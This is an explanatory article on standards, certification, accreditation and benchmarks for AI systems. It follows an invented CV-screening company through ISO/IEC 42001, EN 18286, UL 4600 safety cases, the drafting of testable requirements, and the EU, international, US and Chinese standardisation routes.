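# Standards, certification and recurring benchmarks for AI systems and their operators

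## What standards, certificates and benchmarks are, and who issues them

A technical standard is a written set of requirements or test methods that a recognised body or a group of organisations has agreed on. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover, for example, how a company manages the risks of its systems, the quality of its data and how people oversee the results. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, an organisation or a person meets a standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems. Buyers and governments use all three to judge whether an AI system deserves trust, and the three are easy to confuse.

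An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates the differences. It sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and 200 employers use it. One customer, a hospital group, receives 10,000 applications a year. A recruiter reads the 2,000 that the tool ranks highest and draws up the interview lists, and nobody reads the other 8,000.

### Who writes standards, and for whom

Many standards relevant to AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often publish jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, which help draft the standards through technical committees. Europe also has three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society, according to the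 European Commission.

A company may ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it to comply. The EU's harmonised standards fall between optional and mandatory. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write one to support a particular EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished text, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Official Journal cited EN 18286, on quality management at AI companies, on 14 October 2026.

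Some standards set requirements for a product, and others specify how to measure it. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation plans, runs and reviews its work. Larkfield could fully meet such a standard and still sell a tool that ranks nurses badly.

The word "operator" is confusing in this field because it has two meanings. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, uses it for companies and public bodies. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, an operator is a provider (who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name), a deployer (who uses one under its own authority), a product manufacturer, an authorised representative, an importer or a distributor. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the umbrella term lets lawmakers write some rules for everyone in the supply chain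 while keeping separate duties for separate roles. In a control room or a cockpit, though, the operator is the person at the controls. The safest usage is "operator" for the organisation and "human operator" for the person. Larkfield and the hospital group are then operators, the recruiter who works through the 2,000 CVs is a human operator, and a certificate for any one of them is not evidence about the other two.

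### Conformity assessment, certification and accreditation

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines the vocabulary for checking whether anyone follows a standard. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that stated requirements are fulfilled. For a reader of the result, the most important fact is who did the demonstrating.

If Larkfield's engineers check the tool, that is a first-party assessment. If the hospital group sends its own analysts before it signs the contract, the assessment is second-party, because the group has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An assessor from outside the company is not always a third party in ISO's sense. A consultant whom Larkfield hires and controls still counts as a first party, and ISO classes consumer groups and regulators that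 enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they represent users.

The work can take several forms. Testing follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the tool, such as how often it ranks a qualified applicant below an unqualified one. In an audit, the assessor compares Larkfield's records and practices with requirements fixed beforehand. Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement, since an inspector may examine the tool against only general requirements. Somebody then reviews the findings, decides whether they demonstrate conformity and issues a statement.

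ISO calls that statement a declaration when the provider issues it about itself, and certification when a third party issues it. There is no word for a second party's statement, perhaps because a satisfied buyer simply buys the product. Every such statement has a limited scope, so a certificate for Larkfield's English-language product gives a French hospital very little information. ISO also notes that the assurance is not by itself a legal or contractual guarantee. To keep a certificate valid, the issuer repeats some of its checks at intervals, which ISO calls surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

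Accreditation differs from certification in that it applies to the organizations that assess others. An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certification body, such as the firm that certifies Larkfield, and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. ISO's definition of certification does not require the certifier to be accredited, so a careful buyer has to look for both a certificate and an accredited certifier.

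ISO does neither job. On its web page *Conformity assessment*, it tells visitors that they must find an external certification body. A company that advertises itself as "ISO-certified" means, at best, that another organisation has certified it against an ISO standard.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark produces a score but does not specify what score is good enough, which is the main difference between a benchmark and a standard. Suppose some researchers collect 1,000 CVs, have experienced recruiters rank them, and measure how often a screening tool puts two applicants in the same order as the recruiters did. If Larkfield's tool agrees on 81% of pairs and a rival's on 77%, the hospital group knows which tool matched the recruiters more often, but not whether 81% is acceptable or whether the recruiters' ranking was any good. A standards body could adopt the researchers' benchmark as its test method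 and add a pass mark, and a certification body could then certify tools that reach it.

Benchmarks also tend to come from different people than standards do. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, separate laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. They assign laws to governments and multilateral organisations, and standards and procedures to standards organisations. They leave tools and metrics, where benchmarks most naturally belong, mainly to academia, researchers and industry. In their running example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness demands, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and a certificate records that the system passed. They complain that lawmakers often write the law without the other layers, so two assessors can measure fairness differently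 and both claim to have applied the law.

Writers don't always keep to this division. Agarwal and Nene themselves also write of standards establishing "benchmarks for compliance", where "benchmarks" means required levels rather than sets of tasks. When a company announces that it meets an industry benchmark, it could mean either a required level or a result on a set of tasks, so it is worth asking which.

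A recurring benchmark is one that its organisers repeat at set intervals or after set events, such as the release of a new model. A single round could show that Larkfield's tool beat its rival in March, but it takes a series to show whether screening tools as a group are getting better and whether certified tools are improving faster than the rest.

### The chain of checks

These activities form a chain in which a standards body writes the requirements, an operator applies them, an assessor checks the operator, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. Regulators can step in at several points. *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a slide presentation by Dougherty written at an American accreditation board, shows the middle of this chain as a hierarchy, with the accreditation body above the certification body and the certification body above the organisation it audits.

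The organisations that do the checking have their own standards, the ISO/IEC 17000 family, which are the responsibility of CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. *ISO Management System Standards vs. Conformity Assessment Standards (Part 1)*, from ANSI, the US member body of ISO, warns against treating these as a type of management-system standard. People confuse them because both kinds call for internal audits, competent staff and corrective action. Larkfield would follow a management-system standard to run its own business well, while its certifier follows a 17000-family standard so that other people can rely on its verdicts.

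For Larkfield, the full chain might look like this:

| Who checks | What they check | Standard or rules for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's own staff | The tool and the company's records, before sale | Larkfield's procedures and the law |
| The hospital group | Whether the tool suits its own vacancies and applicants | Its purchasing rules |
| A testing laboratory | How the tool ranks a set of trial CVs | ISO/IEC 17025 |
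| A product certification body | Whether the tool meets a product standard | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| A management-system certification body | How Larkfield plans, runs and reviews its work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| A body that certifies persons | Whether the recruiter is competent to work with the rankings | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| An accreditation body | The laboratory and the three certification bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |
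| A market surveillance authority | Whether Larkfield and its tool comply with the law | Legislation |

Few companies would go through all of these checks, but the table shows how narrow each one is. The laboratory never looks at how Larkfield handles complaints, and the management-system auditor may never run a CV through the tool.

Accreditation bodies also check one another. Representatives of several bodies assess a fellow body against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass agree to recognise each other's accreditations across borders. Two international organisations used to run this system, one for laboratories (ILAC) and one for certification (the International Accreditation Forum, or IAF). On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*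 (2026). IAF calls the peer evaluations rigorous, but it is describing its own system, and accreditation bodies have a common interest in the reputation of accreditation.

Where an EU law requires an outside assessment, only a notified body may carry it out. A notified body is an assessor designated by a member state. A national public authority, called the notifying authority, assesses these bodies and monitors them afterwards. A market surveillance authority enforces the rules on the products themselves.

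Larkfield would assess its own tool, without a notified body. The AI Act treats the tool as high-risk because Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The recruiter's involvement may not change that. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that a tool can still be high-risk when a human makes the final decision, if its output heavily influences who advances. But *Article 43*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of recruitment tools to carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among the uses that Annex III lists, only biometric systems can require a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the others, but must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The 2026 amendments to the Act, on EUR-Lex,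 the EU's legal database, left the rule for recruitment tools unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

### Why a buyer would want a certificate

An outsider will therefore check Larkfield's tool before it goes on sale only if Larkfield or its customers want the check. They have a reason to want it, because the hospital group cannot easily judge the tool on its own. The group sees the 2,000 applicants the tool put forward but never learns how the other 8,000 would have done in the job, so it cannot tell whether the tool finds the best nurses or finds tolerable ones and rejects better ones.

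The classic account of such markets is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of 1/2 and is worth 3/4 to a buyer, who refuses it. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price p up to 2, the average quality is p/2, which a buyer values at 3p/4, less than p. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 3/2 to a buyer. No car is sold, although every car of quality above 0 is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The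 market fails because only owners know the quality of their cars; if they were as ignorant as buyers, the cars could sell at a price between 1 and 3/2. Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. A certificate helps only if the certifier is credible. In Akerlof's example, when employers distrust a school's grades, its able pupils lose too, because they cannot show that they are able.

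Akerlof's argument applies only partly to AI. Larkfield's honest competitors are in the same position as the owners of good cars, and a certificate that buyers believed would let those competitors charge for quality. But Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, whereas Larkfield may not. It has no more idea than the hospital group how the 8,000 would have turned out. When neither side knows, an assessor has to produce the information, which is harder than confirming what the seller already knows.

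The argument also doesn't show that governments should make a standard compulsory. *Theory of Minimum Quality Standards*, Metzger's working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, models competitive markets in which consumers know less than sellers about quality. Metzger agreed that the lemons problem is general in such markets, but found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off. This result most weakens the case for rules that take cheaper products off the market. A voluntary certificate needs less justification, because the hospital group can still buy an uncertified tool if the price is right, but it still has to inform buyers. If Larkfield's certificate covers only its management system, the hospital group learns something about how Larkfield runs its business but nothing about whether the right 2,000 people reached the recruiter.

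## Choosing what the standard should require

A group writing a standard for CV-screening tools must first decide what the standard should cover. Its requirements could apply to how Larkfield runs its business, how it designs and documents the tool, how well the tool does in a test, or the argument Larkfield can give for believing the tool is safe to use. Many standards combine these types of requirement, but assessors check each type differently, and each misses different faults.

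Suppose Larkfield's tool ranks nurses who have taken a career break below equally experienced nurses who have not, and nobody at the company knows about this fault.

### What each kind of requirement would catch

A process requirement might oblige Larkfield to review complaints every month and record what it did about them. An auditor can check this from records and interviews, without running the tool, and one audit can cover every product the company sells. The audit shows that Larkfield follows its procedure, but the faulty tool would still pass. Rejected nurses rarely learn why, so few complain, and Larkfield finds nothing to act on in its monthly review.

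A design requirement might call for a log of every ranking and a screen where the recruiter can see the reasons for a rank and change it. The assessor then has to examine each product separately, though documents and a demonstration are usually enough. The assessor can confirm this way that the features exist, but not that they help anyone. For example, the recruiter reads only the top 2,000 CVs and would never open the record of a nurse ranked 6,000th. Design requirements can also become obsolete if they name a particular technique.

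A performance requirement sets a pass mark on a test, such as agreement with experienced recruiters on 80% of pairs of applicants. Most of the cost comes at the start, from collecting 1,000 CVs and paying recruiters to rank them; rerunning the test on a new version is cheap. The test measures the rankings themselves, but an average can hide poor results on a small group. If 5% of the CVs contain a career break, about one pair in ten includes such a CV. The tool could then agree with the recruiters on 85% of the other pairs and only 44% of these, and still pass with 81% overall. If the recruiters are themselves prejudiced against career breaks, a tool that shares their prejudice would even score higher than one that doesn't.

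The fourth option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Larkfield would have to say what could go wrong when a hospital relies on the rankings and why it thinks each problem is under control. A safety case can draw on all the other kinds of evidence, and it opens the reasoning to criticism. Checking one takes a lot of work because every case is different and the reader has to understand both the software and nursing recruitment. The faulty tool would still pass if neither Larkfield nor the assessor thought of career breaks.

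### Two management-system standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in 2023, is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. EN 18286 is for companies that provide AI systems, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the final version, describes it as primarily for those with high-risk systems. Both are management-system standards and consist mainly of process requirements. The October 2025 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), includes a comparison of their clauses:

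| ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 | What the draft EN 18286 clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context of the organization | 4 Quality management system | Which laws apply, which AI systems are in scope, and the strategy for complying |
| 5 Leadership | 5 Management responsibility | Quality policy, and who answers for what |
| 6 Planning | 6 Planning | Risks to the working of the management system, and quality objectives |
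| 7 Support | 7 Support | Resources, competence and communication |
| 8 Operation | 8 Product realization | Risk management, design, testing, data and documentation |
| None listed | 9 Operation and control | Suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, incident reports and corrective action |
| 9 Performance evaluation; 10 Improvement | 10 Performance evaluation | Periodic reviews, and changes to the system |

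The final version of EN 18286 may differ in places. Its scope statement, for one, no longer mentions improvement.

The draft copies part of its clause on corrective action word for word from clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, so that requirement is a convenient one to trace through to the evidence. An organisation must keep evidence of "the nature of the nonconformities and any subsequent actions taken", and of the results. A nonconformity is any failure to fulfil a requirement. Suppose Larkfield promises to answer complaints within 30 days and takes 70 days to answer one. It records the delay, finds that the complaint went to someone on leave, adds a second reader to the inbox and notes that the next 20 replies went out on time. An auditor picks this entry from the log, reads the emails and checks the 20 dates. This is decent evidence that Larkfield corrects the mistakes it recognises. The career-break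 fault will appear in the log only if it breaches one of Larkfield's requirements.

EN 18286 deals more directly with the product. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing. Under the draft standard, Larkfield first turns its legal duties into requirements for the tool. These must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. Clause 8.4.1 then calls for test plans that set "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results and describe the test conditions so that somebody else can reproduce them. Larkfield's evidence might be a plan requiring 80% agreement with recruiters, a result of 81% and a signed conclusion. An auditor can check that Larkfield wrote the plan before it saw the result, and can ask to see the test repeated.

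But Larkfield chose the 80% figure itself. The draft sets no accuracy level for recruitment tools or any other product, and a company that wrote 60% into its plan would have equally complete paperwork. The legal benefit of following EN 18286 is similarly limited. In the draft's table of legal coverage, the presumption of conformity covers most of Article 17, the duty to draw up technical documentation, and monitoring after sale. A separate standard, prEN 18229-2 (the "pr" marks a draft), covers accuracy.

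The draft also contains advice that might have exposed the career-break fault. It gives recruitment as an example of a field where it is "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about which effects to investigate. But the clause that this example illustrates says only that the company "should consider" consultation. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so Larkfield could skip the consultation and still conform.

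### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17

The European Commission considered adopting the existing ISO/IEC 42001, which could have saved the EU some work, but ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the AI standards are developed, the Commission said that the ISO standard and the Act understand risk in fundamentally different ways and that their management systems have different aims.

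The reply did not elaborate, but the definitions make the first difference fairly clear. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty, which covers anything that could make results better or worse than expected. Losing the hospital contract is a risk to Larkfield in this sense. In the draft of EN 18286, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. If the career-break fault denies 300 nurses an interview and none of them finds out, Larkfield loses nothing, so a company that thinks of risk as a threat to its own plans could give the fault low priority. Under the European definition, the harm to the nurses counts whether or not Larkfield loses anything. Clause 6.1 of the draft does cover risks to the management system itself, but a note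 there warns companies not to confuse them with the risks of the AI system, which come under clause 8.1.

The second difference is the purpose of the management system. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI and organises itself to meet them. Article 17 requires a management system so that each high-risk product complies with the Act. CEN-CENELEC therefore defined quality in the draft as meeting regulatory requirements, and noted that this departs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which also counts customers' expectations. A tool that fills vacancies quickly might delight the hospital group, but it would not have quality under the draft's definition unless it also met the regulatory requirements.

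Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly reply that it requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, which includes the nurses. A conscientious company might find the career-break fault that way. The Commission's verdict also concerned only one article of one law, and the standard it later accepted for that article is a management-system standard too. EN 18286 reworks ISO's clauses on leadership, policy and objectives to fit the new purpose, and a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on what it has.

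There is also a good case for management-system standards in general. A test result applies to only one version of a product, and Larkfield may update its tool every month. Clause 9.3 of the draft requires a procedure for reviewing changes, which will still apply to later versions. A management system can also catch faults that nobody thought to test for. The draft requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and to use feedback from the people affected, so a single well-argued complaint from a nurse could reveal a problem that was not apparent from the 81% figure.

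How useful this is depends on how thoroughly the company looks. ANEC, a European consumer organisation that contributed to EN 18286, approves of the standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC praises it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified" and says it will strengthen safeguards for consumers. The standard does turn legal requirements into verifiable processes, but the stronger safeguards are a prediction by an organisation that helped to write the text. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the finished standard, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, includes the sentence "This standard changes everything". That is a strong claim, given that the draft let providers set the pass mark.

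### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is the best-known attempt to build an AI standard around a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards body, published it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as the car industry's first standard dedicated to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It does not cover how well a human driver watches the road or takes back control.

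Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, a company that helped to create the standard, explain a safety case through three questions. The claims answer "What does safe mean?", the arguments answer "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence answers "Where's the data?" The main parts of UL 4600 list what the answers must cover:

- the construction of the safety case and the analysis of risks
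- interaction with passengers, pedestrians and other road users
- the autonomous functions, including sensing, perception and machine learning
- engineering, testing, software tools and data
- maintenance and the rest of the vehicle's life
- safety measurements in use, and assessment against the standard.

Each clause contains a requirement and a list of prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. The developer must produce certain documents, such as a log of hazards, but may choose its own design process. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects developers to add items to the lists.

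*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that clause 8.4.1 of the voting draft covered perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle. Developers had to support the claim that perception works acceptably with at least the false negative rate, which measures how often the software misses objects that are there, and the false positive rate, which measures how often it reports objects that are not. For example, a shuttle bus's software might miss 10 pedestrians in 20,000 recorded encounters, a false negative rate of 0.05%. Its maker might argue that this is acceptable because the bus never exceeds 20 km/h and a second sensor detected all 10. An assessor could then trace the claim through the argument to the recordings.

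UL 4600 does not settle whether 0.05% is low enough, because it has no pass/fail criteria for safety (*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, 2024). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the difficulty to how safety is defined. A vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. The maker of a dangerous bus could choose a lax target and then provide excellent evidence that the bus meets it.

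The assessor might not object to the target the developer chooses. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team does the substantive technical check itself. The developer also does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company, so the public may never learn what target it chose.

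The main protection against a bad argument is monitoring after launch. UL 4600 requires developers to track safety performance indicators (SPIs), which measure whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the shuttle's miss rate rises to 0.2% in its first winter, the indicator crosses its limit and the maker has to find out why. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) observes that UL 4600 and the literature around it give many examples of indicators but often don't explain how they contribute to safety. It proposes making that reasoning explicit and adding "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators themselves work as expected.

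This protection would be much weaker for Larkfield. When a shuttle overlooks a pedestrian, there is a fair chance that another sensor, a passenger or the pedestrian will notice. But when a good nurse is ranked 6,000th, she never hears from the hospital, and probably nobody notices the error. Larkfield could write a safety case, but its central assumption would be that the tool does not reject the wrong people. Larkfield would have no field data to test that assumption unless the hospital group agreed to interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants.

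### Writing a requirement that assessors can check

Whichever type the drafters choose, two competent assessors should be able to apply the requirement and reach the same verdict. The European Commission reviews harmonised standards for the AI Act against a checklist of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Its main demands are these:

- The requirement is consistent with EU law, and neither interprets the law nor repeats it unsuitably.
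- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are appropriate and reproducible, so that they demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirement concerns the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

*Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, CEN-CENELEC's guidance for drafters, similarly says that a standard needs objectively verifiable requirements and test methods to receive a positive assessment. When about a dozen Commission officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they mainly criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

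Read literally, the last item on the list would rule out much of EN 18286, which has whole clauses on resources and competence. The Commission accepted the standard anyway, presumably because Article 17 is itself a duty on the company, but that reason doesn't apply to a requirement about Larkfield's tool.

A first draft of a requirement on career breaks might read: "The provider shall use suitably qualified staff to ensure that the tool treats applicants with career breaks fairly." This regulates Larkfield's staff rather than the tool, lets the assessor decide what "fairly" means, and provides no test. "The tool shall not unlawfully discriminate against applicants with career breaks" does regulate the tool, but it only repeats the law and leaves the assessor to decide whether the tool breaks it, which is a judge's job.

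The drafters might then try: "The tool shall give applicants with career breaks similar ranks to comparable applicants without them." Now there is something to measure, but not enough to settle an argument. One assessor might compare nurses of the same age and another nurses with the same years of experience, and they could disagree about how close "similar" is. The next version removes those choices:

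> The laboratory shall copy each of the 1,000 nursing CVs in the test set, with a 12-month gap between the two most recent jobs in the copy. It shall move all earlier dates back by 12 months and change nothing else. It shall add each original, one at a time, to the fixed pool of 9,999 other CVs, run the tool on its default settings and record whether the original ranks in the top 2,000. It shall then do the same with each copy. The number of copies that rank in the top 2,000 shall be at least 95% of the number of originals that did so. The laboratory shall run the whole test three times, and the tool shall pass each time.

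Any laboratory can repeat this test if the standard includes the test set and the pool. If 200 originals reach the top 2,000 but only 150 copies do, the tool fails because it needed 190, and the test report records a fault that could have passed all the earlier checks. The wording also does not define unlawful discrimination, which remains a question for the courts.

The drafters cannot use the checklist to decide whether 95% is the right figure. A limit of 50% would be just as clear and reproducible, but Larkfield's faulty tool would easily meet it. The standard would also need a requirement on how well the tool picks nurses, because a tool could pass this one and still not be worth buying. For example, a program that ranked applicants alphabetically would pass every time, since the copies keep their names.

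## Drafting and adopting the standard

One person could write a paragraph like the career-break test in an afternoon, but turning it into a European standard with legal effect takes years because a committee, the national standards bodies and the Commission all have to accept it. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to its citation in the Official Journal.

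### EN 18286 from request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. According to The European Files, the request covered ten topics: quality management, risk management, data governance, conformity assessment, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, robustness and accuracy.

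In 2025 the Commission replaced this request with one based on the final Act. The new version requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. In the request, the Commission also notes that the presumption of conformity can apply to part of a standard, so one weak clause need not disqualify the whole text.

Working Group 2 of JTC 21, the joint AI committee, drafted EN 18286. The group's convenor is from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small companies. National standards bodies appoint JTC 21's experts, so Larkfield would have to persuade its own country's body before it could send an engineer. Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that they help the experts understand the Act and try to catch problems that would later prevent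 citation, but have no vote and do not draft. The Commission cannot change the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

On 30 October 2025 the draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry, which normally lasts 12 weeks. Anyone may comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. In the usual procedure, the committee then revises the text, the national bodies hold a second, formal vote on the result, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.

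After EN 18286 was approved on 12 July 2026, the Commission still had to decide whether the standard satisfied the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave the standard its legal effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

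| Date | Step | Months since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request | 0 |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens | 29 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation takes effect | 41 |

Most of the time passed before the public saw a formal draft, so shortening only the later steps would do little to reduce the total.

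### Skipping the final vote

By the autumn of 2025 the AI standards were badly late, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October to speed them up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two measures. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the standard skips the formal vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. The boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small group, drawn from experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

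Suppose a nurses' union reads the draft of EN 18286 and notices that providers only "should consider" consulting workers. It asks its national standards body to propose "shall consult". Under the usual procedure, the committee must respond before the formal vote, and a national body that dislikes the response can vote against the final text. Under the shortcut, the committee can leave the comment for the next version if enough national bodies support the draft.

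National bodies still vote at the enquiry, but the shortcut removes their second chance to reject the text, and with it much of the pressure to settle comments before publication. Skipping the formal vote saves only the eight weeks it normally lasts, plus the time needed to prepare for it. The small drafting group could save more time, since drafting caused most of the delay, but it also leaves the wording of six standards to fewer people. CEN-CENELEC describe the measures as exceptional and temporary, and the working groups still receive each draft for final comments before the enquiry.

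EN 18286 was approved more than eight months after its enquiry opened, and its scope statement changed in that time. The text therefore did not go straight from enquiry to publication, whether or not the standard took the shortcut.

The companion standards are further behind. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), dated May 2026, went out for enquiry about seven months after EN 18286. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Larkfield would have to decide for itself how much risk of wrongly rejecting nurses is acceptable, although an annex covers setting such criteria where fundamental rights are at stake.

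Some requirements in the risk standard, prEN 18228, also depend on prEN 18229-1, an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The May draft lists prEN 18229-1 without a year of publication. If prEN 18228 needs as long as EN 18286 did between enquiry and citation, it will take legal effect in the spring or summer of 2027, a few months before the high-risk duties apply. Until then, Larkfield can use a cited standard to show that its quality management complies with the Act, but it has no cited standard for risk management.

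Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### International committees, government agencies and consortia

JTC 21 could have relied more on international work. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has existed since 2017 and wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, and each has one vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO allows up to three years for a project, so this route is not much faster than the European one.

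The advantage of SC 42 is that a company selling in 30 countries can follow one standard instead of 30, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text as a European standard. But a committee that has to satisfy the United States, China and the EU has no reason to write its definitions around the EU's AI Act. This is why the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act.

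The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that does not regulate AI companies, has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, NIST collects suggestions from anyone, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a private standards body, which can then change it through its ordinary procedure. The first topics included documentation of datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems.

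A zero draft addresses the slowness of the European process, which took 29 months to reach the enquiry on EN 18286. It also lets people contribute who could never spend years on a committee. The agency gains influence, because whoever writes the first draft largely decides which questions the others discuss. The draft has no legal force, however, and the public can lose its access once a private committee takes over.

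In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a similar effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, for AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or making purchases. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and includes research on agents' security and identity. A way to prove which company's agent is placing an order would help both buyers and sellers, and they need it sooner than a 41-month procedure could supply it.

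In China, the government is much more closely involved in the drafting. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by the end of February 2024 TC260 had published a technical document on how to meet the security requirements. Companies use it for the assessments they submit to the regulator. In 2025 it became the basis for a national standard, which is officially only recommended, but a company that needs the regulator's approval will probably follow it.

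The Chinese document also sets numerical thresholds, which EN 18286 lacks. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the system's answers must be acceptable. These requirements are clear and easy to audit, but the unacceptable answers include those that violate "core socialist values", so a critic of the government could reasonably regard a high score as a defect. The value of the pass mark depends on how acceptable answers are defined, and the regulator has the most say over that definition.

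Private consortia produce standards fastest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, writes a specification for recording where images and other media come from. It released version 2.0 in January 2024, version 2.1 that September and version 2.2 in May 2025. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has a quarterly update schedule. This pace lets a group respond to a new type of attack while the attack is still a threat. But the members choose whom to admit, and nobody outside the consortium has to accept the result. Customers also have to check which version a certificate refers to.

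| Route | Speed | Who can influence the text | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | 41 months for EN 18286 | Experts appointed by national bodies; anyone at the enquiry | Presumption of conformity after citation |
| SC 42 | Up to three years per project | National bodies and their experts, worldwide | None unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
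| NIST zero drafts | Faster start, then the standards body's usual pace | Anyone at first; later the standards body's participants | None |
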